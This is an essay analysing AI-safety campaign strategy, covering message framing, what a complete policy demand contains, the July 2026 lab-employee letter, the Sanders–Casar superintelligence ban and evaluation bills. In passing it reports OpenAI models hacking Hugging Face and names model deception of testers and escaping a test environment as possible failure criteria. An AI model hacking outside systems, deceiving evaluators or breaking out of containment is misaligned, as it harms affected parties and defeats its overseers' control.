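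This supports Forlini's view that a warning should say who must do what. But only five messages were tested, and the best ones all included the actor, the consequence and the remedy, so it is impossible to tell how much the remedy contributed. A message that named a culprit but no remedy might have done equally well. The weaker messages were hopeful, which makes them a poor proxy for a frightening thread like Coxon's. The dial measured persuasiveness, and the test did not end with a petition or letter.

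The survey also found that 85% of respondents wanted stronger laws to make AI safe, but 80% distrusted the British government's ability to control it. People who hold both views would support a bill in a poll but might not write a letter about it, because they doubt the government would enforce the law well. In Witte's terms, they lack response efficacy. A more detailed bill would help only if it addressed that doubt, for instance by having an independent regulator enforce it.

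### Separating the frame from the demand

A *frame* is the aspect of a problem that a message puts first, such as jobs or extinction. Any frame can come with or without a demand, but discussions of AI campaigns often don't separate the two. The LessWrong post, for example, contrasts a PauseAI protest that drew about 300 people with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. It treats this contrast as a real-life repeat of the British trial's result. But the petition also opposed a single project that someone could cancel, and signing it took less effort than going to a march. The difference in numbers could come from the frame, the demand or the effort required.

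Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about jobs can create "policy demand", by which they mean public pressure on politicians in general. Their messages varied in theme and style, for example by citing a consensus or telling a story. Shreedhar describes an Extinction Rebellion trial that did vary the call to action, but it varied only the wording and was about climate change.

A trial could separate the two by giving four groups of people a short warning from the same AI researcher. Two groups would read about extinction and two about jobs. In each pair, only one message would end with two extra sentences asking the legislature for a specific measure and telling readers how to support it. The measure would have to be the same in both pairs, or the trial would mix up the two again. A temporary pause in training more capable AI might work, since it could plausibly slow job losses as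 well as reduce the risk of extinction.

The outcome should be an action, such as signing a petition on an outside website, and researchers should count only people who complete the form. Everyone needs the same opportunity to sign, but a petition placed directly after the message would itself be a call to action, which the groups without a demand are not supposed to receive. The researchers could instead show everyone several optional links at the end of the survey, including one to the petition.

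The percentages below are invented to show how the trial would distinguish three explanations.

| Explanation | Extinction, no demand | Extinction, with demand | Jobs, no demand | Jobs, with demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The missing demand is what holds extinction back | 20% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| A demand helps both frames, and extinction is still weaker | 20% | 25% | 25% | 30% |
| Only the frame matters | 20% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

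A demand adds five points to the extinction message in both rows, so a trial with only the two extinction messages could not tell the rows apart. They differ in the *interaction*, which is the gain from a demand under extinction minus the gain under jobs. The interaction is five points in the first row and zero in the second. It could also be negative, because a demand might do more for the message about jobs if workers think of retraining as their own responsibility.

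Interactions take large samples to detect. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × (sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four groups) / *d*²

where *p* is the share who sign in each group and *d* is the interaction. For the first row this gives about 2,270 people per group, or roughly 9,100 in all. By comparison, about 2,300 people in total would be enough to detect a five-point gain that was the same for both frames. An interaction half as large would need about 36,000 people, more than the climate megastudy recruited.

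Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people, or about $8 each. At that rate, recruiting 9,100 people would cost about $75,000. For that price, a campaign group could learn whether its extinction message needs a demand, a different frame or both. The result would apply only to the demand tested, and a vague or implausible demand could fail for reasons unrelated to extinction.

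## What a policy demand has to contain

Before anyone could run that trial, they would have to write the demand. This is harder than it sounds, because a sentence such as "Congress must regulate AI" gives a legislator nothing to draft. A complete demand has six parts:

1. what should change
2. who can change it
3. what it applies to, which requires a definition or a threshold
4. when it starts and ends
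5. how someone would check compliance
6. what happens to violators

A request for a lower speed limit outside a school can easily include all six parts. Drivers must slow to 20 miles per hour, and the council can order them to. The limit covers one street during school hours from the start of term. A camera records speeds, and drivers who break the limit pay a fine. In demands about AI, the first part is often right but the third is difficult, because people disagree about how to measure what they want to restrict. Two American texts from 2026 show how much serious demands can differ.

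### The July letter

On 28 July 2026, about a week after news that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. Society "may need the option to buy time", they said, but competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They therefore asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development.

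In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) points out that the letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that "they don't want a pause" but wanted to be able to have one later, with a third party to support it.

The letter states the change it wants, which is for the government to start supporting work on tools. It names a target only loosely, because "the U.S. government" could mean the president, who can open talks with China, or Congress, which can pay for research. The letter limits its scope to automated AI research but does not define it, and by July AI was already writing most of the code at some of these companies. It gives no deadline, no way to check whether the government has complied, and no consequence if it doesn't.

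In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks the letter's vagueness was deliberate and wise. It let people sign without agreeing that a slowdown was already necessary or that AI might kill everyone. The initial 1,224 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the letter. Willison gives a later count of 1,324. Support varied by company. On the evening of publication, one observer divided each company's signatures by its staff numbers from LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind.

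Nate Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He welcomed the letter but thought it played down the danger. He wanted it to ask for "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz preferred that wording but thought many of the signatories would not have signed a letter that used the word "stop". Soares's version makes the purpose clearer but leaves the six parts as incomplete as before, because it adds no date, definition or means of enforcement.

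A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter questioned the letter's target. The reader argued that letters from employees work when they put pressure on managers, as when OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive, and that officials in Washington have less reason to listen. But several of the signatories run the companies, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that they could not simply carry out their own request because no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Only governments can bind all the competitors at once, so the target was sensible, though the letter described it too broadly.

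### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The second text is a bill that asks for much more. Sanders and Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced it on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon's thread. Walker (2026), in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. She also notes that the sponsors had not yet released the full text. They released it on 23 September, so Coxon could have pointed readers to a press release and a summary, but not to the bill itself.

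The press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, presents the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" if its technology advanced beyond its ability to operate safely, and Meta and Anthropic had made similar commitments. The sponsors argued that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to honor them.

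The Act would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence and would pause work on other advanced AI. The demand is addressed to Congress, though a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would do much of the work. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

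The pause ends when these conditions are met, not on a set date. A president who disliked the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who disliked the pause could end it sooner by filling them quickly and issuing weak rules. If the sponsors wanted a temporary measure, they could have set the pause to expire on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it.

To comply, companies would have to submit plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and the "corporate death penalty", which usually means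 dissolving a company. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The Act would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. It would impose a pause at home immediately rather than wait for other countries. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a domestic pause without an international agreement. The July letter describes the same competitive problem but calls for international tools first and leaves the slowdown for later.

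Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the Act. In *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. But some groups that worry about superintelligence had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking the issue seriously but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

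The Associated Press reported that the Act was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump was also describing superintelligence as a race for America to win. By November Casar was talking about a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. He thought it might attract some Republicans. Any such bill would have to start again in the next Congress, because unpassed bills lapse when the current one ends on 3 January 2027.

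### How broad is "a broad range"?

The Act is most vulnerable on the third part, what it applies to. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

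Suppose an agency listed 100 cognitive tasks, and a model matched people on 15, outperformed them on 30 and did worse on the other 55. A court could reasonably call the 45 tasks on which it matched or outperformed people a "broad range". The model would then be illegal, even though it was worse than people at most of the tasks. A company could hardly predict the ruling, because "broad range" doesn't specify a number.

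OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill. According to Walker, the company's president thought the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals human reasoning. Such a system would also match people across a broad range of tasks. As the summary worded it, the ban could therefore have applied to a product already on sale, although Sanders described his target as a mind "smarter than any human".

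The bill's text is narrower. Stan reports that it covers systems that beat human performance in "most domains or tasks". The model in the example would not be covered, because it outperforms people on only 30 tasks out of 100. But coverage still depends on who writes the list of tasks and which people take the test. The same model might beat an average adult on 70 tasks and a specialist on five. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes draft treaty text, uses a stricter definition, AI that is smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. That would exclude today's models, but also a system that could overpower humanity while remaining poor at a task such as writing jokes.

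Any definition based on performance is also hard to apply to a ban on *developing* superintelligence, because the ban has to take effect before someone finishes building the system, and nobody can test a system before it exists. This is presumably why the Act also lists six "precursor" characteristics, which it defines as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. Examples include a system's ability to deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction and modify its own functions.

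The precursors widen the ban again. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critique in a libertarian magazine, notes that a system with even one of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their own press release of 23 September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". If so, the Act would prohibit models that companies already use. Reason adds that criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer could face prison for misjudging a loosely defined trait.

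Supporters could reply that today's best models are dangerous enough to ban, and the July incidents give them some evidence. But the Act would then ban much of current frontier AI, which is more than its title suggests. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about medical breakthroughs, so he does not seem to want to ban everything that speeds up research.

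The pause has a clearer boundary. It applies to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Engineers can estimate this figure before training starts with a common approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and fall just below the line. With 20 trillion tokens, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and fall above it. An inspector can check how much computing went into a model, but that doesn't measure what the model can do. As training methods improve, models below the line will be able to do things that once required far more computing.

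### Slogan or policy

A year before the Act, some critics argued that a ban on superintelligence is not a policy. They were responding to the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a prohibition until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that the statement had more than 50,000 signatories.

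A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball's newsletter, called one policy demand a "political slogan thinly veiled as a policy proposal" and compared it to "defund the police" and "build the wall". The reader argued that such slogans convey that something must happen without specifying what. Another reader complained that the demand had no definitions or thresholds.

These were readers' comments, but Ball, a former White House staffer, also opposed the statement. Marketing AI Institute introduced his argument by asking, in a heading, whether the proposal was "counterproductive and silly". Ball and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, disagreed partly about definitions. According to *Should We Ban Artificial Superintelligence?*, an unsigned account of their disagreement, Tegmark argued that a law would not need to define superintelligence,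 because it could set safety standards and require companies to show that their systems would not cause particular harms.

That answer deals with the definition by changing the demand. A company that met the standards could presumably go ahead, so the policy would be closer to drug licensing than to a prohibition. This gives the critics some support, since the petition's word "ban" would not describe the law Tegmark had in mind.

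A better reply is that a petition lets voters settle on a principle, and legislators and their lawyers then work out the details in a statute. This is compatible with Ball's own view of government. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he described democratic government as "sort of meant to be reactive", with the public having an impulse and the government responding to it. A petition is one way to express that impulse. Ball could still object that this particular impulse can't be turned into workable policy.

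The record so far supports both sides. A draft treaty appeared within about a month of the October statement, and a bill with a threshold, penalties and an agency to enforce it appeared within a year, so people can turn the slogan into legal text. But the drafting moved the difficulty that critics had identified from the word "superintelligence" to the phrases "most domains" and "could lead to". The legislative process is supposed to repair such wording. The sponsors tightened one phrase between their summary and the bill, and a committee could tighten more.

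The October statement also includes a condition for ending the measure, which the July letter lacks. The condition is loose, since it doesn't specify whose agreement would count as scientific consensus, but it allows for the ban to end. The Act, by contrast, would make the ban permanent.

Ball later became head of strategic futures at OpenAI and signed the July letter. He wrote that he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for it "would be negligent". His position is consistent if he objects to committing to a restriction before anyone knows how to carry it out.

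### More modest demands, and Plan A

Some demands go further than preparing for a slowdown but stop short of banning superintelligence. They would let companies continue but require them to disclose more or pass outside tests. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Before deploying one of the most advanced systems, a developer would have to give a federal programme detailed information about it, including its training data, architecture and weights (the values of its parameters). In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI welcomes the bill because it would tell the government what companies are building and direct testers to examine loss of control. MIRI's support shows that people who want a halt may also back a weaker measure as a first step. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and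 LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors and no floor debate.

Evaluation bills avoid some of the definition problem. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also mentions systems that match or exceed human cognition across most domains, but there the phrase describes what testers should look for. If testers misjudge whether a system fits that description, a company may face an unnecessary test, whereas a similar mistake under the Act could send someone to prison.

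A demand for evaluation should specify the consequences of failing the test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two company proposals on this point. Anthropic proposed a system like aircraft certification, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. OpenAI proposed an evaluator that could not block deployment. Both companies could truthfully say they support outside testing, so a campaigner who demands only "independent evaluation" might get OpenAI's version, under which a dangerous model could still be released.

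The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows how much drafting even these demands require. Its list of defined terms includes "frontier developer", "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization". Some states have already done this drafting and passed laws. On the day Sanders announced his ban, the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI safety called recent incidents with AI agents "a warning shot", in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Supporters of a ban had only a summary of their proposal at that point.

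The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, takes a position between the letter and the Act. Its "Plan A" recommends a brief worldwide halt to AI development, followed by governance that keeps progress fairly slow and under control, whereas Sanders and Casar would never allow superintelligence. The July letter asks only for the means to arrange a halt, while Plan A also asks for the halt itself. A supporter of Plan A could therefore sign the letter as a first step, and someone like Ball, who hopes those means will stay unused, could sign it too. Kokotajlo presents the plan alongside rough probabilities for how governments and companies will behave, which he revised after the July letter to be more optimistic.

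### One warning, three demands

The same warning can lead to any of these demands. The table lists three invented demands that could follow from the warning "AI companies may soon build systems that nobody can control." They are written as if a campaign were planning for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

| | Evaluation | Pacing tools | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should change | A federal evaluator tests each new model before the company uses or sells it | The government pays for tools that can verify a slowdown | Nobody may develop superintelligence |
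| Who can change it | Congress, starting with the Senate Commerce Committee | The House and Senate appropriations committees | Congress |
| What it applies to | Models trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | Data centres able to train such models | Systems that beat specialists on 90 of 100 listed tasks, and training runs above a set size |
| When it starts and ends | 1 January 2028, with a review after five years | Work begins on 1 October 2027; a prototype is due a year later | On signing, until Congress repeals it |
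| How someone checks | The evaluator inspects training records and tests the model | Outside experts try to hide a training run from the tools | Inspectors monitor large data centres |
| What happens to violators | Fines, and an order not to use the model | Congress withholds money from an agency that misses the deadline | Prison, and closure of the company |
| What the reader does | Phones both senators by 29 January 2027 and asks them to sponsor the bill | Writes to their representative by 1 March 2027 and asks for the funding | Phones their representative by 29 January 2027 and asks them to sponsor the bill |

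All three demands have an entry for every part, but each has a different weak point. The evaluation demand lacks a pass mark, so the evaluator could find that a model deceives its testers and still not know whether to block it. The campaign would have to name at least one result that counts as failure, such as a model breaking out of its test environment.

The pacing demand is weakest on the last part. It places duties only on the government, so no company can violate it, and an agency that loses its funding is even less likely to finish the work. It is also the least satisfying answer to a frightened reader, since full success would produce tools that nobody has yet agreed to use. Its advantage is that the check is easy to understand, because the result depends on whether the outside experts manage to hide a training run.

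Scope remains the hardest part of the ban. The threshold of 90 tasks out of 100 is specific, but it can be tested only on a finished system, so the ban would depend mostly on the limit on training runs. The campaign would have to choose a figure for that limit too, and defend it. A low limit would prohibit models that people already use, while a more efficient method may get around a high one.

The three also differ in how well they address the warning. One of the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so a law requiring tests only before public release would not have covered it. The evaluation demand in the table therefore applies before a company uses a model, including internally. Covering internal use may matter more to safety than the size of the fine. The Sanders–Casar Act also covers internal deployment.

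The public appeal can leave out much of the table. A speaker could follow the warning with two sentences: "Congress should make companies pass a federal safety test before they use or sell their most powerful models. Phone both your senators by 29 January and ask them to sponsor the bill." The threshold, the inspections and the fines can go in a briefing for the senators' staff. Somebody has to write that briefing before the speech, or there will be no answer when a senator's office asks which bill the speaker means. ControlAI, a campaign group, has gone further in Britain and drafted a bill itself.

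A large demand can also come with a call to action that is too vague to connect to it. MIRI's *Take Action*, a page from about 2024, proposes an international "off-switch", meaning the agreements and infrastructure to shut down hazardous AI projects, but mainly asks readers to start conversations about the risks. MIRI reasons that leaders respond to constituents, and that decision-makers need to understand the issue well enough to cope with surprises, which they would not learn from support for one specific policy. Conversations may help with that, but readers cannot tell whether the ones they have bring the off-switch any closer. If they phoned their senators about a bill, they could at least find out whether either had sponsored it.

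## What a specific demand costs

Asking senators to sponsor a particular bill carries risks that a plain warning avoids. The demand can drive away people who share the worry but don't support the remedy, damage the standing of the expert who makes it, commit a campaign to a bad policy, or fail publicly. There is some evidence for the first risk from polling and a little for the second from an experiment. The other two are mostly conjecture.

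### Fewer people agree on the remedy

Each detail in a demand gives someone a reason not to sign. The heads of the three leading laboratories, for example, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which made no specific policy demand, but not that year's pause letter.

Voters show a milder version of the same pattern. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely American voters chose between pairs of opposing statements about AI. The institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), reports that 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports that 69% supported prohibiting superintelligence until someone proves it safe. The institute campaigns for that prohibition and wrote the statements, so both figures may be high. The 14-point gap is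 too large to be sampling error, though differences in wording could explain some of it.

A specific demand may still be worth making even if it lowers support by 14 points. If 83 people in 100 accept the principle and 69 accept the demand, the demand leads to as much action as the principle once it makes each supporter about 20% more likely to act (83 ÷ 69 ≈ 1.2). A campaigner who wants letters to Congress might well get that increase, given that a specific plan raised vaccinations about ninefold in the tetanus experiment, but one who wants signatures from chief executives probably would not. This calculation also ignores anyone the demand turns into an active opponent.

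Some specific demands bring people together. In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, and 99 senators voted to remove it. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht credits the vote to popular opposition that former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn helped to channel. The opponents all wanted the moratorium removed, but blocking a bill is easier than writing one because opponents do not have to agree on their reasons or on what should replace it.

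A speaker can also look for demands that people with different views could support. Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, prefers measures that help, or at least do little harm, "according to many perspectives". His list includes outside testing of the latest models, better protection for whistleblowers, and planning how an international slowdown would work before there is political will for one. Someone who opposes a slowdown today could support the first two without supporting the third.

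When campaigners leave out a demand so that a coalition will hold together, they may end up leaving out the danger as well. The head of a French AI safety think tank describes a joint submission that about ten organizations drafted for an international consultation. Most of them had signed a call for "red lines" on AI, but the final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the drafters feared that officials would dismiss the whole submission if it named a risk they doubted. After hesitating for two weeks, the think tank declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

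### The expert as a witness

A researcher who reports a danger is like an expert witness in court. A jury might trust a pathologist's finding on the cause of death less if she also argued for a particular sentence, because jurors would wonder whether she had shaped the evidence to support it. On this reasoning, Coxon was right to leave the law to others.

In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether climate scientists lose credibility when they advocate policies. They showed more than 1,200 Americans a Facebook post by a fictional scientist and varied what he wrote. His credibility held up when he called for action in general or for limits on emissions from coal power stations. It fell only when he recommended building more nuclear power stations. So the effect on credibility seems to depend on which policy the expert picks. AI researchers may lose credibility more easily than climate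 scientists, since some critics already suspect them of promoting their employers' products.

Officials may be less forgiving than the public. The head of the French think tank believes that diplomats invite his organization partly because it seems technical, and that international institutions limit how far pure advocacy groups can get. He proposes that some organizations advise from inside while others campaign from outside.

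Leaving policy out of his thread gave Coxon only limited protection. Six days after he posted it, Axios reported that he would appear with Sanders and Bannon at an event for "pro-human" AI. After that, anyone who wanted to could link him to Sanders's bill.

Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, thinks experts worry too much about respectability. Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan for approaching legislators, argues that most policymakers have never heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk, so the obstacle is ignorance more than disbelief. If that is right, a cautious expert is protecting a reputation with people who have not yet heard the warning. But this is an argument for speaking plainly about the danger, which an expert could do without recommending a law.

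### Committing to the wrong policy

Technical demands go out of date. Leicht wrote in September 2025 that a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around rules for models trained with 10²⁵ operations, would "basically be unworkable today". Leicht argued that the right policy depends on facts that keep changing, such as how competitive Chinese models are and how much of a system's ability comes from computing power used after training. A year later, Sanders and Casar set the threshold for their pause at the same 10²⁵ operations.

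Leicht doubts that a popular movement can change its demands as quickly as an expert can revise a recommendation, because members who joined for one goal may see a new one as a betrayal. He contrasts AI with road safety, where campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and point to the number of deaths each time. Nobody has a comparable figure for the risk of extinction, so leaders would struggle to show their members that a new demand was better than the old one.

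The Future of Life Institute has changed its demands without much visible damage. It asked for a six-month pause in 2023 and a conditional prohibition on superintelligence in 2025, then published a list of 33 principles in 2026, and its allies became more varied over that period. But an institute with paid staff can change course more easily than a mass membership can. One of Leicht's readers objected that populist movements often keep expanding their goals, citing the Brexit campaigners. The reader added that this rarely produces good policy, so the objection doesn't resolve Leicht's main worry.

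Drafters can reduce the problem by letting an agency revise a threshold or by giving a law an expiry date. A warning without a demand can't be fixed this way, and it can also lead to bad policy. Readers who accept that a technology is powerful and dangerous may decide to build it first. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the extinction risk to a wide audience, partly motivated the founding of OpenAI.

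Leicht gives another reason to be specific. He points out that legislators who hear only that voters want AI regulation can satisfy them with rules that do little about catastrophic risk. His advice to avoid a mass movement may still be sound, but this point favours a precise demand from anyone who does speak publicly.

### Losing in public

Unlike a warning, a bill can lose a vote, which shows every legislator how little support it had. Leicht argues that politicians care little about a few thousand activists in themselves, but treat them as a sign of a larger mood. By the same logic, a bill with two cosponsors might persuade them that the mood does not exist. A partial victory can also disappoint, as when the House weakened the nuclear freeze resolution before passing it in 1983.

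There is little evidence that defeats on AI have had this effect, and California offers a counterexample. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a frontier AI safety bill, in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Wiener had at least learned from the first bill which provisions the governor would not accept, and advocates who never ask for anything have no way to learn what a legislature would refuse. One case cannot show that defeats are harmless, and a national campaign that lost repeatedly might fare worse.

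### Policies that nobody promotes

The four costs matter most to someone deciding whether to make a new demand. In a 2025 series of essays, Jason Green-Lowe argued that AI governance already had plenty of proposals and too few people to promote them. Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that wrote its own model legislation. He listed eleven "orphaned policies", which researchers had proposed but nobody had fully drafted or taken to a decision-maker.

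One proposal was a windfall clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to share most of any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. Researchers had worked out sample payment brackets in 2020, but nobody had written the paragraph a company would add to its charter. Another proposal was a waiver to let competing laboratories discuss safety standards without breaking antitrust law, but nobody had drafted the letter for an official to sign.

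Green-Lowe estimated that the equivalent of 202.5 full-time staff worked on research into American AI governance and 55.75 on advocacy, about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He based this on job titles from websites and LinkedIn and did not publish the list, so the figures are approximate and hard to check. He also had an interest in the conclusion, because major funders had turned his group down. Still, his account of drafting shows what a research paper can leave out. Congressional staff often asked which department would run the new office he proposed. His team first considered the National Institute of Standards and Technology, then learned from its employees that the agency did not want to enforce anything.

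One reader replied that most ideas should be dropped before anyone drafts them, because some would do harm. For example, compulsory insurance might make companies more reckless, and easier visas for AI researchers might help spies. The reader thought only three of the eleven policies were clearly good and urgent. Green-Lowe accepted that there should be many more ideas than drafts, but he complained that the field spent most of its effort on ideas, even though an idea should take far less work than a bill.

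A second reply, from someone at the French think tank, was that more people agree on the risks than on the solutions, so raising awareness might be more urgent than arguing for any one policy. The think tank later searched 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance and found that fewer than 1% mentioned a risk to humanity's existence. Another reader, who used a language model to check each submission, found that about 7% mentioned loss of control or something close to it. The submissions came from organizations interested enough in AI to write in, so many officials have probably heard even less about these risks.

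This is good evidence that officials need an explanation, but not that the explanation should come without a demand. The think tank's head argues that an official who adopts a recommendation without understanding the reason for it will drop it as soon as it becomes inconvenient. He also thinks campaigns often go wrong by raising awareness without requesting anything. In a half-hour meeting with a minister who has never heard of loss of control, campaigners should probably spend most of the time explaining the danger, but they could still use the last few minutes to ask for a bill.

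### Whether to build a broad movement

Leicht's larger objection is that he expects organizers to recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or technology companies in general, because arguments about loss of control have not drawn crowds. He predicts that these concerns, which are easier to act on, will take over until catastrophic risk is one item in an "everything bagel of populist commitments". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among striking Hollywood writers, residents protesting against a data centre and researchers studying superintelligence.

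Leicht also thinks a movement would use up two assets that AI safety already has. One is popular support for regulation, which helped defeat the moratorium because senators believed it was spontaneous. If funders had organized the callers, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed them as "astroturf", meaning fake grassroots. The other is the credibility of experts. Research on environmental protest suggests that radical activists can help moderates as long as people see the two as separate, but Leicht doubts that anyone would see AI safety groups that share donors as separate.

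Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI and that organized constituencies will shape the result. If the AI safety movement stays out of politics, he said, "its concerns will be left out." He does not think a persuasive argument can match the industry's money and influence without support from allies who have power of their own. He expects people to protest about jobs, surveillance and children, and he sees these problems as symptoms of the same unaccountable power that worries people who fear extinction.

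John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, agrees even though extinction is his main concern. "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination," he told Transformer. He also thinks the main task is persuading people they can make a difference, which is close to what Witte called efficacy.

Sherman's career gives Leicht some support. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down. The center evidently thought his words could damage its reputation. But this shows the risk of careless speech more than the risk of working with unions, and a small group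 of experts could also speak carelessly.

Events since then have not clearly proved either side right. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control at its first meeting in October. Catastrophic risk therefore reached the government's agenda without a mass movement behind it, and growing populist anger about AI did not displace it. McCoy's prediction, however, was about whether it would survive into legislation, which is still unknown.

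The two sides are closer on tactics than their headlines suggest. Leicht recommends narrow organizations with real constituencies, modeled on Encode, a youth group that made progress on laws against child sexual abuse material. He would welcome similar groups for workers and artists. When Sherman accused him of wanting to keep the public out, Leicht replied that he objected only to building popular engagement strategically. They still disagree about whether AI safety groups should organize and fund these constituencies as one movement.

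### A text that unions, churches and AI-risk groups could share

The Future of Life Institute has tried to unite them. In January 2026 it brought about 90 political, religious and community leaders to a New Orleans hotel. The guests did not know who else was coming, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a report in The Verge reprinted by the Institute for Family Studies. The meeting led to the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which was published on 4 March and contains 33 principles. Early supporters included Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, the American Federation of Teachers and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The declaration's website now lists 908 individuals and 313 organizations.

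Some of the principles are fairly specific. Companies would have to test chatbots before release for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts, and label AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work. Executives responsible for catastrophic harm would face criminal penalties. The declaration also repeats the institute's 2025 call for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. Other principles, such as "Genuine Value Creation", would be hard to turn into law.

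Even the specific principles lack some of the six parts of a complete demand. They state what should change and sometimes suggest a penalty, but they don't name a legislature, define a threshold or set a date. Signing also commits people to little. In the version of Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) dated to the New Orleans meeting, signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. That may be why Mustafa Suleyman could sign even though he had set up a team at Microsoft in 2025 to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence".

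The vagueness helped produce agreement. According to AIChief's *AI's political resistance rises*, which summarizes The Verge's reporting, 94% of those at the meeting approved even the least popular position. But the institute had chosen the guests, and people can approve a principle more easily when they aren't asked to support a bill.

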